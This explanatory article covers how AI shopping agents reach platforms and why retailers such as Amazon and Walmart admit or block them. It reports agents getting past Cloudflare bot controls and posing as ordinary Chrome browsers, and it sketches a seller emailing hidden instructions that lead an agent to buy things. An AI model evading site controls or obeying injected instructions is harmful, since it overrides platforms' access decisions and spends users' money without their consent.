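# Why Online Platforms Welcome, Tolerate or Block AI Agents

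## AI agents and the ways they reach an online platform

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out a task with several steps, such as finding a product and buying it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Perplexity and Meta all offer agents that can shop, book travel, fill in forms or manage accounts on websites for their users. The online platforms that own these websites, such as shops, marketplaces, booking services, banks and social networks, designed them for human visitors and depend on those visitors for much of their income. Each platform now has to decide whether to let agents in, and on what terms.

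By late 2026, agents can complete ordinary web tasks unaided. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum on a test site. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes. Access has become a limiting factor because, according to The Information, many real websites treated such agents as bots and blocked them.

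Suppose a woman who buys her groceries from the same online supermarket every week asks her AI agent to repeat last week's order, keep the total under $80, and switch to cheaper brands if necessary. The agent could fetch the supermarket's pages and read them, work in her browser while she is logged in, or use an interface that the supermarket has built for software. What the supermarket can see and control differs greatly between these routes, even if the groceries delivered are the same.

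### Fetching pages

An AI agent can reach a platform by fetching its pages. A program on the AI company's servers requests a page, such as a supermarket's page for rice. The supermarket's server returns the page as text and code, and the model picks out the prices. OpenAI's program for this is ChatGPT-User. According to OpenAI's documentation, it may visit a web page when someone asks ChatGPT a question.

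An ordinary fetch gets the woman little more than a price list. It carries nothing that ties it to her account, so the agent cannot see last week's order or fill her cart, and she has to place the order herself. Even the price list may have gaps, because simple fetching programs cannot run the scripts that many sites use to fill in their pages, as Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*.

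For each request, the supermarket sees the time, the page requested, the sender's internet address, and a user-agent string, which is a line of text naming the visiting program. Any program can copy that string, but OpenAI publishes the internet addresses that ChatGPT-User works from, so the supermarket can check whether a visitor with that name really comes from OpenAI.

If the supermarket doesn't want these visits, it can refuse them by name or address, or slow them down. It can also state its wishes in robots.txt, a public file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages of a website. But OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a person starts the visit, and Google says that the fetchers its users trigger generally ignore the file.

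Afterwards, the server's log records that ChatGPT-User read the rice page at 9:14, but not for whom or whether the visit led to a sale.

### Working in the user's own account

A browser agent operates web pages made for people by clicking and typing. In the loop that Wang and colleagues describe, the model receives a screenshot, the page's underlying structure, or both. It chooses an action, such as clicking a button, and other software performs it in the browser. The model then receives the changed page and chooses again.

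The agent has to be logged in to do the shopping. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ways this happens. The agent takes over a browser in which the user has already logged in, works through a browser plug-in, or uses login cookies that the user hands over. A login cookie is a small piece of data that lets a site recognize someone who has already signed in. Once logged in, the agent opens the order history, puts last week's items back in the cart, finds that they come to $91, replaces the rice and the coffee, and pays with the saved card.

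Whether an AI agent asks the user before paying depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 agents as they stood at the end of 2025. ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval for a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet went ahead once the user had started it.

On this route, the supermarket sees every search, every page viewed and every item added to or removed from the cart, but it may well not notice that software is doing it. Many browser agents run on Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, so their user-agent strings look ordinary. Some run on the user's own computer and reach the site through a home internet connection. The agent also uses the woman's own login cookie.

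Some agents that use a browser openly identify themselves as agents, though many do not. In March 2026, Google added to its documentation a named user agent, Google-Agent, for agents that run on Google's servers and act on web pages at a user's request. Staufer and colleagues note that ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, so that a website can verify where they came from.

The bigger difficulty is controlling what the agent does. The supermarket's systems let an agent inside the account do anything the account holder may do, including changing the delivery address or reading two years of past orders. The $80 ceiling exists only in the woman's instruction to her agent, so the supermarket does not know about it and cannot enforce it. If something looks odd, the supermarket can demand a CAPTCHA (a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), end the session or suspend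 the account, but each of these also affects the customer.

The purchase is also poorly recorded, since it looks like any other in the order history. If twelve cartons of milk arrive instead of two, the supermarket's records may show only that the woman's account ordered twelve, which isn't enough to determine whether she, the agent's developer or the shop is responsible. The developer may have a better log, but users can't count on seeing it. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces in 10 of the 30 agents, while 12 offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice that the user had hit a usage limit.

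### Using an official agent channel

An official agent channel is a way for software to access a platform, built by the platform with stated permissions and limits. It usually uses an API (application programming interface), a documented way for one program to request data or actions from another. The supermarket publishes the requests it will accept (search for a product, add it to the cart, place the order) and the required format for each, so the agent doesn't need a page with pictures and buttons.

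Many agents can also connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services and tools. It spares developers from writing a new kind of connection for every service. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported MCP, so agents are fairly well prepared to use it. However, a shop can choose to offer no MCP connection, or one that lets agents search for products but not buy them.

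Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced a channel of this kind on October 21, with an Agent Gateway, Agent Profiles and terms for AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), customers can require their approval for every purchase or let the agent buy up to a spending limit, and Walmart keeps the agent's purchases separate from the customer's personal orders. Radar Digital's *Walmart announces Agent Gateway for shopping with AI* (2026) adds that customers will also be able to withdraw an agent's access. At the time of the announcement, Walmart planned to start the Gateway as a beta for companies and developers and introduce the profiles in November.

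If the grocery errand goes through a channel like that, the woman links the agent to her account once, and the supermarket issues a delegated credential, a token that lets the agent act for her without her password. The credential's scope lists the actions it permits. Each request then identifies both the agent and the customer. If the scope covers orders but not addresses, any attempt by the agent to change the delivery address fails, whatever its reasoning. The supermarket can also enforce the $80 ceiling as a spending limit, refusing a $140 order if the agent misreads its instructions. If twelve cartons of milk turn up, a well-designed channel can show which agent ordered them and whether the woman approved.

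There is also a technical argument for the channel. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports Walmart's claim that its customer-facing site can be slow and error-prone for automated programs. Walmart has an interest in steering agents toward an entrance it controls, but its claim is still in tension with the view of Pattison and colleagues that the fundamental bottlenecks are no longer technical. An agent that can finish a task on a website may still do so slowly or sometimes make mistakes.

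Official channels limit users because an agent on one can do only what the platform has chosen to offer. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) notes that the platform usually defines API access, through the requests it accepts and its agreements with developers, whereas an agent working in a user's account exercises permissions the user already has. If a supermarket left unit prices out of its channel, an agent looking for the cheapest rice would have to go back to the web pages to find them. A channel may also serve only one company's customers. In December 2025, OpenAI and the grocery service Instacart launched an app that let people fill a cart and pay for it inside ChatGPT, but it did not help people whose agents came from other companies.

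### Crawlers and user-authorized agents

Crawlers were visiting websites long before AI agents were. A crawler is a program that collects pages in bulk for a company's own index or training data. A user-authorized agent acts for a particular person, within what that person is allowed to do on the platform. Google's documentation similarly distinguishes crawlers, which discover and scan websites automatically, from fetchers, which typically make a single request for a user. OpenAI runs both kinds of program. GPTBot gathers pages that may go into training its models and OAI-SearchBot serves its search features, while ChatGPT-User visits pages at a user's request.

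A crawler might copy forty thousand of the supermarket's product pages and buy nothing, while the woman's agent looks at a dozen and places an order. The two also differ in authority. Zhang and Xu stress that the agent acts for someone who already has permission to do the same things by hand. A crawler doesn't act for any such customer. A site owner may reasonably want to block crawlers but admit agents like hers, a wish that Fayolle and colleagues also describe.

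Agents are sometimes hard to tell apart from crawlers. Pattison and colleagues, who argue for wider access for agents, concede that an agent choosing a restaurant may scrape reviews from many pages or have a sub-agent do it. For about half a minute, it will look much like a small crawler.

A platform often cannot tell the two apart, mostly because agents don't have to identify themselves. Only 7 of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined published stable user-agent strings and address ranges that a website could use to verify them, and 6 used strings resembling Chrome's together with home or local internet addresses. A familiar company name is not enough to tell them apart either. Wang and colleagues put their test site behind the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for a large share of the web. The controls blocked requests that ClaudeBot sent from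 Anthropic's servers, but the Claude agent, running in a browser on the researchers' machine, completed its tasks. A site owner who read the list of blocked requests could easily conclude, wrongly, that the site had kept Claude out.

Better detection would help with only part of this. Wang and colleagues found that typing, scrolling and mouse movements set all seven agents apart from their human participants, so a platform that measures such things may learn that software is in control, but not whom it works for. A thief's program with a stolen password and the woman's agent in her own browser both present a valid login. She consented only to her agent's use of the account, and she did so in a conversation the supermarket wasn't part of. Unless the agent provides some proof of her consent, the supermarket has to guess whether she gave it.

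### Welcoming, tolerating and blocking

An agent can now put groceries in a cart and pay for them. According to PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026), the retailer decides whether the agent gets in. A platform welcomes agents when it builds or licenses a way for them to get access, and tolerates them when it leaves them alone without promising access. It can block them with a signal (a line in robots.txt), technology (a CAPTCHA or a rejected internet address), a contract (a clause in the terms of service) or a lawsuit.

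These definitions depend on what the platform does, regardless of whether the agent gets through. This distinction matters because blocking often fails. With Cloudflare's controls switched on, six of the seven agents still finished their tasks on the test site. A shop whose controls fail in this way is still blocking agents rather than tolerating them, and it may well sue later. Toleration is hard to recognize from outside because an agent that gets through may have gone unnoticed. It is also risky for developers, who can spend months adapting an agent to a shop's pages and have no agreement to invoke if the shop suddenly blocks it.

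Retailers' choices about AI agents became public in the fall of 2026, when Amazon banned Meta's assistant Muse while Shopify, which provides the software behind many online shops, welcomed it. Goswami (2026), in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, describes this split as the first sign of battle lines. Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant altogether and then blocked it, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. By November, some retail sites accepted holiday shoppers' agents and others did not, according to Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026).

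One platform may welcome some agents, tolerate others and block others at the same time, so talk of sides can mislead. The supermarket could disallow GPTBot in robots.txt, leave ChatGPT-User alone because it sometimes sends a customer, open a gateway to agents that register, and block any unregistered browser agent it finds in a customer's account.

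## What an agent's visit adds to or takes from a platform's profit

Whether the supermarket should want the woman's agent depends largely on what she would do without it. If she would take her order to a rival that accepts agents, the supermarket loses the whole sale by blocking hers. If she would do the shopping herself, the supermarket keeps the sale and also gets a visit from a person, who sees the advertisements that bring it income and may buy chocolate that was never on the list.

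### Ready buyers and extra sales

The best-measured gain comes before agents buy anything, when a person asks an AI assistant what to buy and then clicks through to a shop. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that such visits to US retail sites rose 91% in a year. They ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits and brought in 103% more revenue per visit. On Cyber Monday 2025, the purchase rate was only 17% higher than for other visits, and revenue per visit only 35% higher. *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in August 2025, visitors from AI services were still 9% less likely to buy than others.

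Adobe counts consumers who click a link, not purchases by agents, so its numbers are weaker evidence about agents than they seem. Someone who has already had an assistant compare six coffee machines is also close to buying when she arrives. The shop might have made that sale anyway, so high conversion doesn't show that the assistant added to its sales.

Link counts also miss most of the people an assistant influences. *Straight to the Product* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched the AI conversations of a consumer panel with the same people's browsing at twenty large retailers. After an assistant recommended a store or one of its products, 89% of visits to that store showed no sign of the assistant's link, and 54% followed a web search. Among people who hadn't visited the store in the past week, 2.07% of answers naming a specific product were followed by a visit to its page within a day, compared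 with 0.02% in earlier weeks. This suggests that assistants send shoppers to pages they would not otherwise have visited, although the study was observational and recorded visits rather than purchases. Both researchers work for Scrunch AI, which has a commercial interest in the subject.

Once they arrived, the shoppers an assistant had sent behaved much like anyone else. They looked at two or more products in 31% of these visits, compared with 26% of their other visits, and used the store's own recommendations about as often as usual. An agent that completes the purchase brings the retailer the order without the browsing, so a retailer can consistently welcome shoppers sent by an assistant and still block agents.

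### What the platform loses

Some platforms earn a great deal from that browsing. Amazon took in $19.8 billion from advertising in the second quarter of 2026, according to eMarketer's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. Advertisers pay a marketplace to show their products to people. When an agent reads the page instead, the marketplace must either charge advertisers for views no person made or identify those views and leave them off the bill. Amazon argued in its lawsuit against Perplexity that AI traffic forces it to do this filtering. Filtering is much harder when an agent looks like an ordinary Chrome browser, so even a platform that benefits from agents' orders has a reason to want agents to identify themselves.

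The platform also loses impulse purchases. The woman's agent has a list and an $80 limit, and the bakery page doesn't tempt it to buy anything extra.

The supermarket also learns less about her. When she shops by hand, it can see that she opened the page for the organic coffee, went back, and bought the cheaper one. When an agent shops for her, its clicks mostly show how the model searches, and her reasons stay with the AI company, in her conversation with the agent. If the agent orders through an official channel, the supermarket may receive only the order. Over time this can lead to disintermediation, in which a platform loses its direct relationship with the customer to an intermediary.

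Agents also make comparison easier. Pattison and colleagues count lower switching costs among the benefits to users, and Hadfield and Koh note in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that lower search costs can intensify competition between sellers. A shop with the cheapest rice in town should benefit, while one that relied on customers not checking will have to cut its price or lose the order.

Serving agents' visits also costs the platform money. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* that even useful automated tools can overwhelm a website at scale. Much of the evidence on the size of this burden concerns crawlers, so it is hard to apply to shopping agents. In a case that reached court in 2000, for example, one auction aggregator's crawler generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. The relevant figure for a shop is the cost per order. If a visit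 costs one cent and one agent visit in twenty ends in a purchase, each order carries 20 cents of traffic costs.

Fraud and mistakes lead to refunds, disputes and extra work for staff. Dishonest sellers and advertisers may also find agents easier to trick than people. *Are AI Agents interacting with Online Ads?* (Stöckl and Nitu, 2025) cites an experiment in which agents without good defenses clicked deceptive pop-ups 86% of the time.

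### A formula for admitting agents

A short formula can bring these gains and losses together. It is this reference's own illustration, with invented dollar amounts:

gain per agent order = s·m − (1 − s)·a − c

Here *s* is the share of agent orders the platform would lose if it blocked agents, *m* is its margin on an order, *a* is the profit from advertising and impulse purchases that a human visit adds, and *c* is the extra cost of an agent order, including traffic, fraud and filtering.

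Suppose agents bring a supermarket 100 orders, 30 of which would go elsewhere if it blocked them. With a margin of $4 an order, the supermarket earns $120 on those 30. The other 70 customers would have visited themselves, and if each human visit adds $3, the supermarket gives up $210. Extra costs of $0.20 an order come to $20, so it loses $110 in total, or $1.10 per order. If a human visit adds only $0.50, the supermarket gives up $35 instead of $210 and gains $65 overall.

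Rearranging the formula gives the point at which admission starts to pay:

admit agents if s > (a + c) / (m + a)

With m = $4 and c = $0.20, the threshold is about 46% when a = $3 and about 16% when a = $0.50. So two supermarkets could sell the same groceries at the same margin and face the same agents, yet only one of them would be right to block the agents.

The hardest number to find is s. Counting agent orders would overstate the gain, because some of them replace orders customers would have placed by hand. A platform could instead admit agents for a randomly chosen half of its customers and compare the two halves by total orders, human and agent combined.

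Even a good estimate might not last, since s depends on what rivals do. If every supermarket in town blocks agents, the woman has nowhere to send hers, and s is close to zero for all of them. Once a large rival lets agents in, s rises for the rest. Blocking could therefore look sensible to a whole industry for years and then suddenly become unprofitable.

### How agents respond to advertisements

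The formula assumes that an agent's visit earns no advertising income. If a visit earns b, the threshold falls to (a + c − b) / (m + a). In the example with a = $3, advertising income of $1 per agent order would lower the threshold from 46% to 31%. Experiments on 2025 models suggest that b can be above zero, though it may depend heavily on the form of the advertisement.

Stöckl and Nitu built a hotel-booking site with a banner advertisement and sponsored listings. They gave four agents ten booking tasks, most of them for romantic trips, and ran each task ten times. Over 100 runs, each agent clicked the banner between 29 and 59 times and the sponsored listings between 0 and 20 times. Many of the clicks led to bookings. GPT-4o, for example, clicked the banner 59 times and booked through it 56 times. Advertisers might pay for these clicks, so a platform that excludes all agent traffic from its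 bills could be losing income. But the banner promoted a romantic luxury hotel with a Valentine's discount, which was close to what most of the tasks asked for. When a task asked for a cheap hotel, the agents nearly always chose the cheapest one.

Advertisements that rely only on visual appeal did worse. For *Machine-Readable Ads*, Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl (2025) copied an Austrian news site and ran 300 baseline trials with three models. In 120 trials that involved subscribing, the agents clicked a strip labeled "Order Now" at the bottom of the screen 79 times and a link in the page header 40 times. They never clicked the side banners, which also led to the subscription page. After the researchers gave those banners a proper button in the page's code, agents did click one. Agents also made unplanned purchases. When entering a sweepstake required a subscription, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet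 bought one in every trial, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 70%.

Neither experiment shows whether agents are less likely to choose a product because someone has paid to promote it. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, using a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They asked each model to choose one for a typical buyer. For each of eight product categories, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly varying prices, ratings, review counts and labels. Because they assigned the labels at random, they could isolate a label's effect. The table shows the effect on a product that a model would otherwise have chosen 10% of the time.

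| Model | With a "Sponsored" label | With an "Overall Pick" label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.9% | 42.6% |

A sponsored label reduces a product's chance of being chosen by much less than a good position increases it. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. An advertiser who pays for a top position could easily benefit overall despite the label. Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain ranked list like one an API might return, and telling the models to ignore position made little difference. A platform could therefore keep selling prominent positions through an official agent channel.

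Position on the page might be awkward to sell, though. GPT-4.1 favored the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted its preference from the bottom row to the top. An advertiser would need to know which model and version was reading the page.

If platforms learn to sell to agents, shoppers may be worse off. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market with six sellers, one platform, and an agent with the biases of real models. Separate learning algorithms set the platform's product rankings and the sellers' bids and descriptions. Consumer surplus, meaning the quality buyers got minus the price they paid, was 37% lower than with honest ranking by quality. The simulated agent was a fixed formula that always bought something and could not go to another platform. A real developer would have good reason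 to fix an agent that kept buying poor products, so the platform's income from exploiting these biases may be less secure than the simulation implies.

All of these experiments used models that newer ones have since replaced, and none included a customer with a long purchase history and firm preferences. The results are evidence that some advertising can influence AI agents, but they are a less reliable guide to how much a platform should expect to earn from it.

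### What happens when sellers change their prices

The formula also treats the margin as fixed, but sellers may raise or lower their prices once software does the comparing. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, AI models with no instructions about price were roughly as sensitive to it as human shoppers are, and became much more so when told to prioritize it. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) presents an economic model in which AI sometimes makes products more expensive.

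Three firms sell one product each, one premium, one mid-range and one basic. A platform hosts two of the firms and takes a fixed share of their sales, while the third sells elsewhere. Buyers differ in how much they care about quality, which is measured by θ. A buyer gets a benefit of θq − p from a product of quality q at price p.

Without AI, buyers consider only the two hosted products. They give full weight to whichever attribute, price or quality, differs more in proportion between the products, and multiply the weight of the other by a fraction δ, between one half and one. When the firms have settled on their best prices, price differs proportionally more than quality, so buyers undervalue quality, which limits what the premium firm can charge.

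The AI has access to information about all three products and each buyer's taste. Under assistance, it shortlists the best two for that buyer, who then makes the same imperfect comparison. Under delegation, it selects the best product and the buyer only approves the purchase. Both arrangements expose the hosted firms to an outside competitor, which tends to lower their prices. But delegation also makes the choice fully reflect quality, so the premium firm may be able to charge more. The outcome for the platform and for consumers as a group depends on which products the platform hosts.

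| Hosted products | Assistance, compared with no AI | Delegation, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Premium and basic | Consumers gain and the platform loses | Both may gain, both may lose, or only one gains |
| Premium and middling | Both may gain, or only one gains | Both may lose, or only one gains |

An example of delegation shows how the platform and consumers can both gain. The numbers are this reference's own calculation from the paper's price formulas. The three products have qualities of 2.5, 0.9 and 0.5, tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and δ is 0.75. The platform hosts the premium and basic products. With the agent, the premium price rises from 1.58 to 1.70 and the basic price falls from 0.16 to 0.05. The platform's commission income rises by about 4% and total consumer surplus by about 1%. Premium buyers pay more, but cheaper basic products and access to the middling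 one benefit consumers by more than that loss. For both to gain this way, the middling product has to be good enough to help consumers but not so good that it undercuts the premium one.

Now suppose the qualities are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, δ is 0.9, and the premium and middling products are on the platform. The premium price rises again, but competition from the basic product, now within reach, lowers the middling price and the commission on it. Although the agent picks the best available product for every buyer, the platform's income falls by nearly 2% and consumer surplus by less than half a percent.

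Assistance can also benefit both the platform and consumers when it weakens price competition. The middling firm may stop competing for bargain hunters and keep its price up for everyone else, which lets the premium firm charge more as well. The platform then earns more commission. Consumers as a group can still gain if enough of them move up to the premium product or buy the basic one when they would otherwise have bought nothing.

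Guo and colleagues also let the platform choose freely. Without AI, it would host the premium and basic products. With AI, in the cases where the model produces stable prices to compare, it would do at least as well by allowing delegation and hosting the premium and middling products as under any other AI arrangement. Yet that choice can leave the platform, consumers, or both worse off than without AI.

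The model's AI belongs to the platform, whereas the woman's agent comes from another company. Guo and colleagues say that their results for a given pair of products and a given AI arrangement also hold for an outside provider. But a platform cannot choose how someone else's agent works, and an outside provider might rank products to increase its own income. The AI in the model knows every buyer's taste perfectly and ranks products only by their value to the buyer. The platform earns commissions but has no advertising to lose, so the model leaves out a, the term that separated the two supermarkets above. The model doesn't settle whether a platform should block agents, but it gives good reason to doubt any forecast that holds prices constant or assumes they must fall.

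### Dependence on the agent's owner

The company behind the agent may send shops its customers' orders for free at first and charge for them later. By then, blocking the agent could cost a shop much more than it would have at the start.

The supermarket with little advertising, where a human visit adds $0.50, gains $0.65 from each agent order when s is 30%. If its customers got used to shopping by agent, so that after a few years 80% of those orders would go elsewhere if it blocked them, the formula would put the gain from admitting agents at $2.90 per order. The larger gain would also expose the supermarket to a larger fee, because the agent's owner could charge up to $2.90 per order before the supermarket would do better by blocking. At that fee, the supermarket would keep $0.90 on an order that used to bring in $4.50 when the customer came in person.

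The owner might not be able to charge that much, particularly if several agents compete for the same shoppers. It could also make money by selling influence over what its users buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 frequent readers of e-books each picked one from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people chose those titles substantially more often when a chat assistant actively promoted them than when they had paid placement in ordinary search results. The advertising money that a shop loses to agents may thus go to the company that runs the assistant, and the shop may have to pay that company to be recommended at all.

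A careful retailer might therefore reject an agent that is profitable today, or admit it only on terms that keep the retailer in direct contact with its customers. It could also support several competing agents so that no single agent owner controls most of its orders. But holding out is risky if other retailers admit the agent, because customers may leave anyway.

### Predictions by business model

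An **advertising-funded site**, such as a free news site, has the least reason to admit agents. It earns almost nothing from orders, so m is close to zero and the threshold rises above 100%. An agent's visit either replaces one by a reader who would have seen the advertisements or adds traffic that earns nothing. Marro and colleagues likewise expect that sites that depend on human attention may not want to replace blanket blocking with rules that let agents in. Such a site should block agents or charge them for each visit, unless it also sells subscriptions that agents can buy.

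For a **dominant marketplace**, s is low because most customers would come anyway, and a is high because brands pay to reach them. It should block outside agents and build its own assistant, so that it keeps the customer data and can still sell prominence. Amazon's block on Meta's assistant fits this prediction. This strategy is safe only while customers care more about the marketplace than about their agents.

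A **challenger retailer** has little advertising income to protect, and many agent orders would come from people who normally shop somewhere else. It should therefore admit agents and make its product information easy for them to read. Sugue reports that, by Adobe's measure, AI systems could readily use only 63% of the content on the average US retail homepage, and 55% for grocery shops. The challenger also has the most to fear after it admits agents. eMarketer warns of a race to the bottom on price, and a small retailer would find it hard to refuse to pay a fee to the company that sends it most of its customers.

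With **subscription software**, the customer has already paid, so m is the value of keeping the subscription and s is the share of agent users who would cancel if their agents stopped working. Advertising hardly matters. But one agent may do the work of five employees who each needed a paid account, or copy the customer's data into a rival product. A software company should admit agents through an API, charge by use rather than only by the number of users, and be slower to allow bulk exports.

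A **public service** has no profit to protect, but the formula still works if m stands for the public value of a completed application. With a at zero, the threshold is c/m. If a completed benefit claim is worth $50 to the public and the agent adds $5 in errors and fraud checks, admitting agents is worthwhile when more than 10% of their users would otherwise fail to apply. The service should readily let agents look up rules and fill in forms, but ask for proof of authority before they change a bank account. Scarce appointments are an exception. If only 40 driving tests are available this week, an agent that books one helps its user but doesn't increase the number of people who can take the test.

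## Why Amazon blocks shoppers' agents and Walmart admits them

If the profit formula is right, a dominant marketplace with a large advertising income should block outside agents and build its own, and a challenger should let them in. Amazon and Walmart make a good test because they sell many of the same things to many of the same American households, and deal with the same AI companies and the same kinds of thieves. Yet Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September 2026, while Walmart became one of Muse's partners.

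That much fits the prediction, but Amazon says it blocks agents to protect its customers, and a company that cared only about safety could have done many of the same things.

### Amazon's dealings with agents

Amazon's dispute with outside agents began in about late 2024, when it asked Perplexity to stop using its agents on Amazon's site, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Perplexity agreed, then started again when it released its Comet browser, and Amazon eventually sued. According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity's Comet hits Amazon's policy wall*, Amazon requires an outside agent to identify itself and accept the platform's decision about whether it may shop there. Amazon compared agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which identify themselves to the businesses they deal with. Perplexity replied that an agent has the same permissions as its user, and called the policy gatekeeping.

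Meanwhile, Amazon was building its own assistants. Customer Experience Dive reports that 300 million customers used Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, in 2025. In May 2026, Amazon replaced Rufus with Alexa for Shopping. Customers had to click an icon to open Rufus, but the new assistant answers in the search bar by default, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). While Amazon was keeping other companies' agents out of its store, its Buy for Me tool was buying products from other companies' websites for Amazon's customers. Amazon says that the tool's range grew from 65,000 products at launch to more than half a million.

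Amazon also seeks to make money from AI shopping outside its own store. It now offers other retailers the technology to launch their own shopping assistants, starting with the fashion brand Kate Spade (Walk-Morris, 2026, *Amazon offers AI agent tech to other retailers*). In June 2026, it advertised in ChatGPT, where an ad can bring a person, rather than an agent, to Amazon's site.

Meta released its AI agent Muse in early September 2026. MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026) reports that Amazon blocked Muse after Meta refused to keep it off Amazon's site. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) says that Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI. Amazon says it applies the same policy to every outside agent, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), and users of OpenAI's Dots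 and of another agent, Instinct, also reported trouble shopping on Amazon.

On September 23, a few days after the block, Amazon began letting the companies that sell on its site use its Seller Assistant inside other AI tools, according to *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026). The first was Amazon's own Quick, with a beta version for Anthropic's Claude. A stroller merchant could now bring Amazon sales data into Claude, even though parents could not use Muse to buy the strollers.

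### Amazon's reasons

Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency when it blocked Muse. It also said that Muse's access would violate the conditions of use customers had accepted (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). The security worry is reasonable because Muse can connect to its user's email and calendar, so a dishonest seller might email the user hidden instructions that lead the agent to order something. Amazon would see a valid login and a saved card. When the unwanted parcel arrived, the customer would probably complain to Amazon rather than to Meta.

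Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has put more weight on the poor service outside agents provide. In the fall of 2025, he complained that they had no personalization or shopping history and often got prices and delivery dates wrong, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports. A year later, he told investors that few customers were shopping through agents because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going directly to a retailer.

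Other companies have also had trouble making AI shopping good enough. OpenAI scrapped a tool called Shopping Research because it was too slow, according to Modern Retail (2026), and Amazon's cloud business delayed its own product for retailers for the same reason.

But Jassy's complaints about prices and history apply better to a chatbot than to a browser agent. A chatbot that relies on last week's copy of a product page may well give the wrong price. An agent working in the customer's account sees the price and delivery date the customer would see, and can open the order history. Amazon has also disallowed ChatGPT-User, ChatGPT's page fetcher, in its robots.txt file, so it is partly responsible if ChatGPT then quotes an old price.

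Critics think Amazon is mainly protecting its business. SiliconANGLE suggested that the real issue in the Perplexity dispute might be the advertising Amazon could lose. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* treats the blocks as a defense of Amazon's territory and advertising income. The consultant Scot Wingo told Modern Retail (2025) that Amazon wants to be the "front door" of online shopping rather than its back end. Wingo's company helps brands and retailers prepare for AI agents, so he stands to gain if they spread.

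Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from Jassy. At Davos in January 2026, he said that any partnership would need the right "value exchange" between agents and retailers, according to Lessin's *My Interview With Andy Jassy*. He repeated the condition in November at an event held by the news outlet Semafor. According to IT之家, he said there that Amazon had never ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they must first give customers a good experience and both sides must get fair value. A payment to Amazon would make up for lost advertising, but it would not make an unsafe agent safe. In the formula, better agents would lower *c*, the extra cost of an agent order, while a payment from the agent's owner would have the same effect as *b*, the advertising income from an agent's visit.

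Jassy also said in November that Amazon was talking to each of the companies behind these agents. He had already told investors in October 2025 that Amazon was having such conversations and expected to form partnerships over time (Modern Retail, 2025). After more than a year of similar statements, Amazon had still not let shoppers' agents in, so his latest remarks are weak evidence that it soon will.

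### Walmart's path

Walmart started with only OpenAI, agreeing in the fall of 2025 to let people buy its products inside ChatGPT. By late October 2026, it was also working with Muse and had announced its Agent Gateway for other companies' agents.

Walmart complains that its ordinary site works poorly for automated programs, which is similar to what Jassy says about agents at Amazon. Walmart responded by building a better way for agents to access its store, while Amazon responded by blocking them.

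AI for Ecommerce and Amazon Sellers, a newsletter for online merchants, argues that Walmart and Target opened their catalogs to outside assistants because challengers have less to lose, not because their AI teams are better. It acknowledges that Amazon has two decades of purchase history and accurate prices, which an outside agent may lack. But it warns that these are only today's advantages, and that people who get used to asking an assistant for everything may stop opening Amazon first.

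### What the two companies have at stake

Neither company publishes its profit from advertising alone, so any comparison is rough. Amazon's advertising revenue was $19.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its total operating income in the following quarter was $28.1 billion, according to Newsroom America. Assuming half of the advertising revenue were profit, advertising would account for about a third of a typical quarter's operating income. Its share of the profit from Amazon's shops would be higher, because total operating income includes the cloud business.

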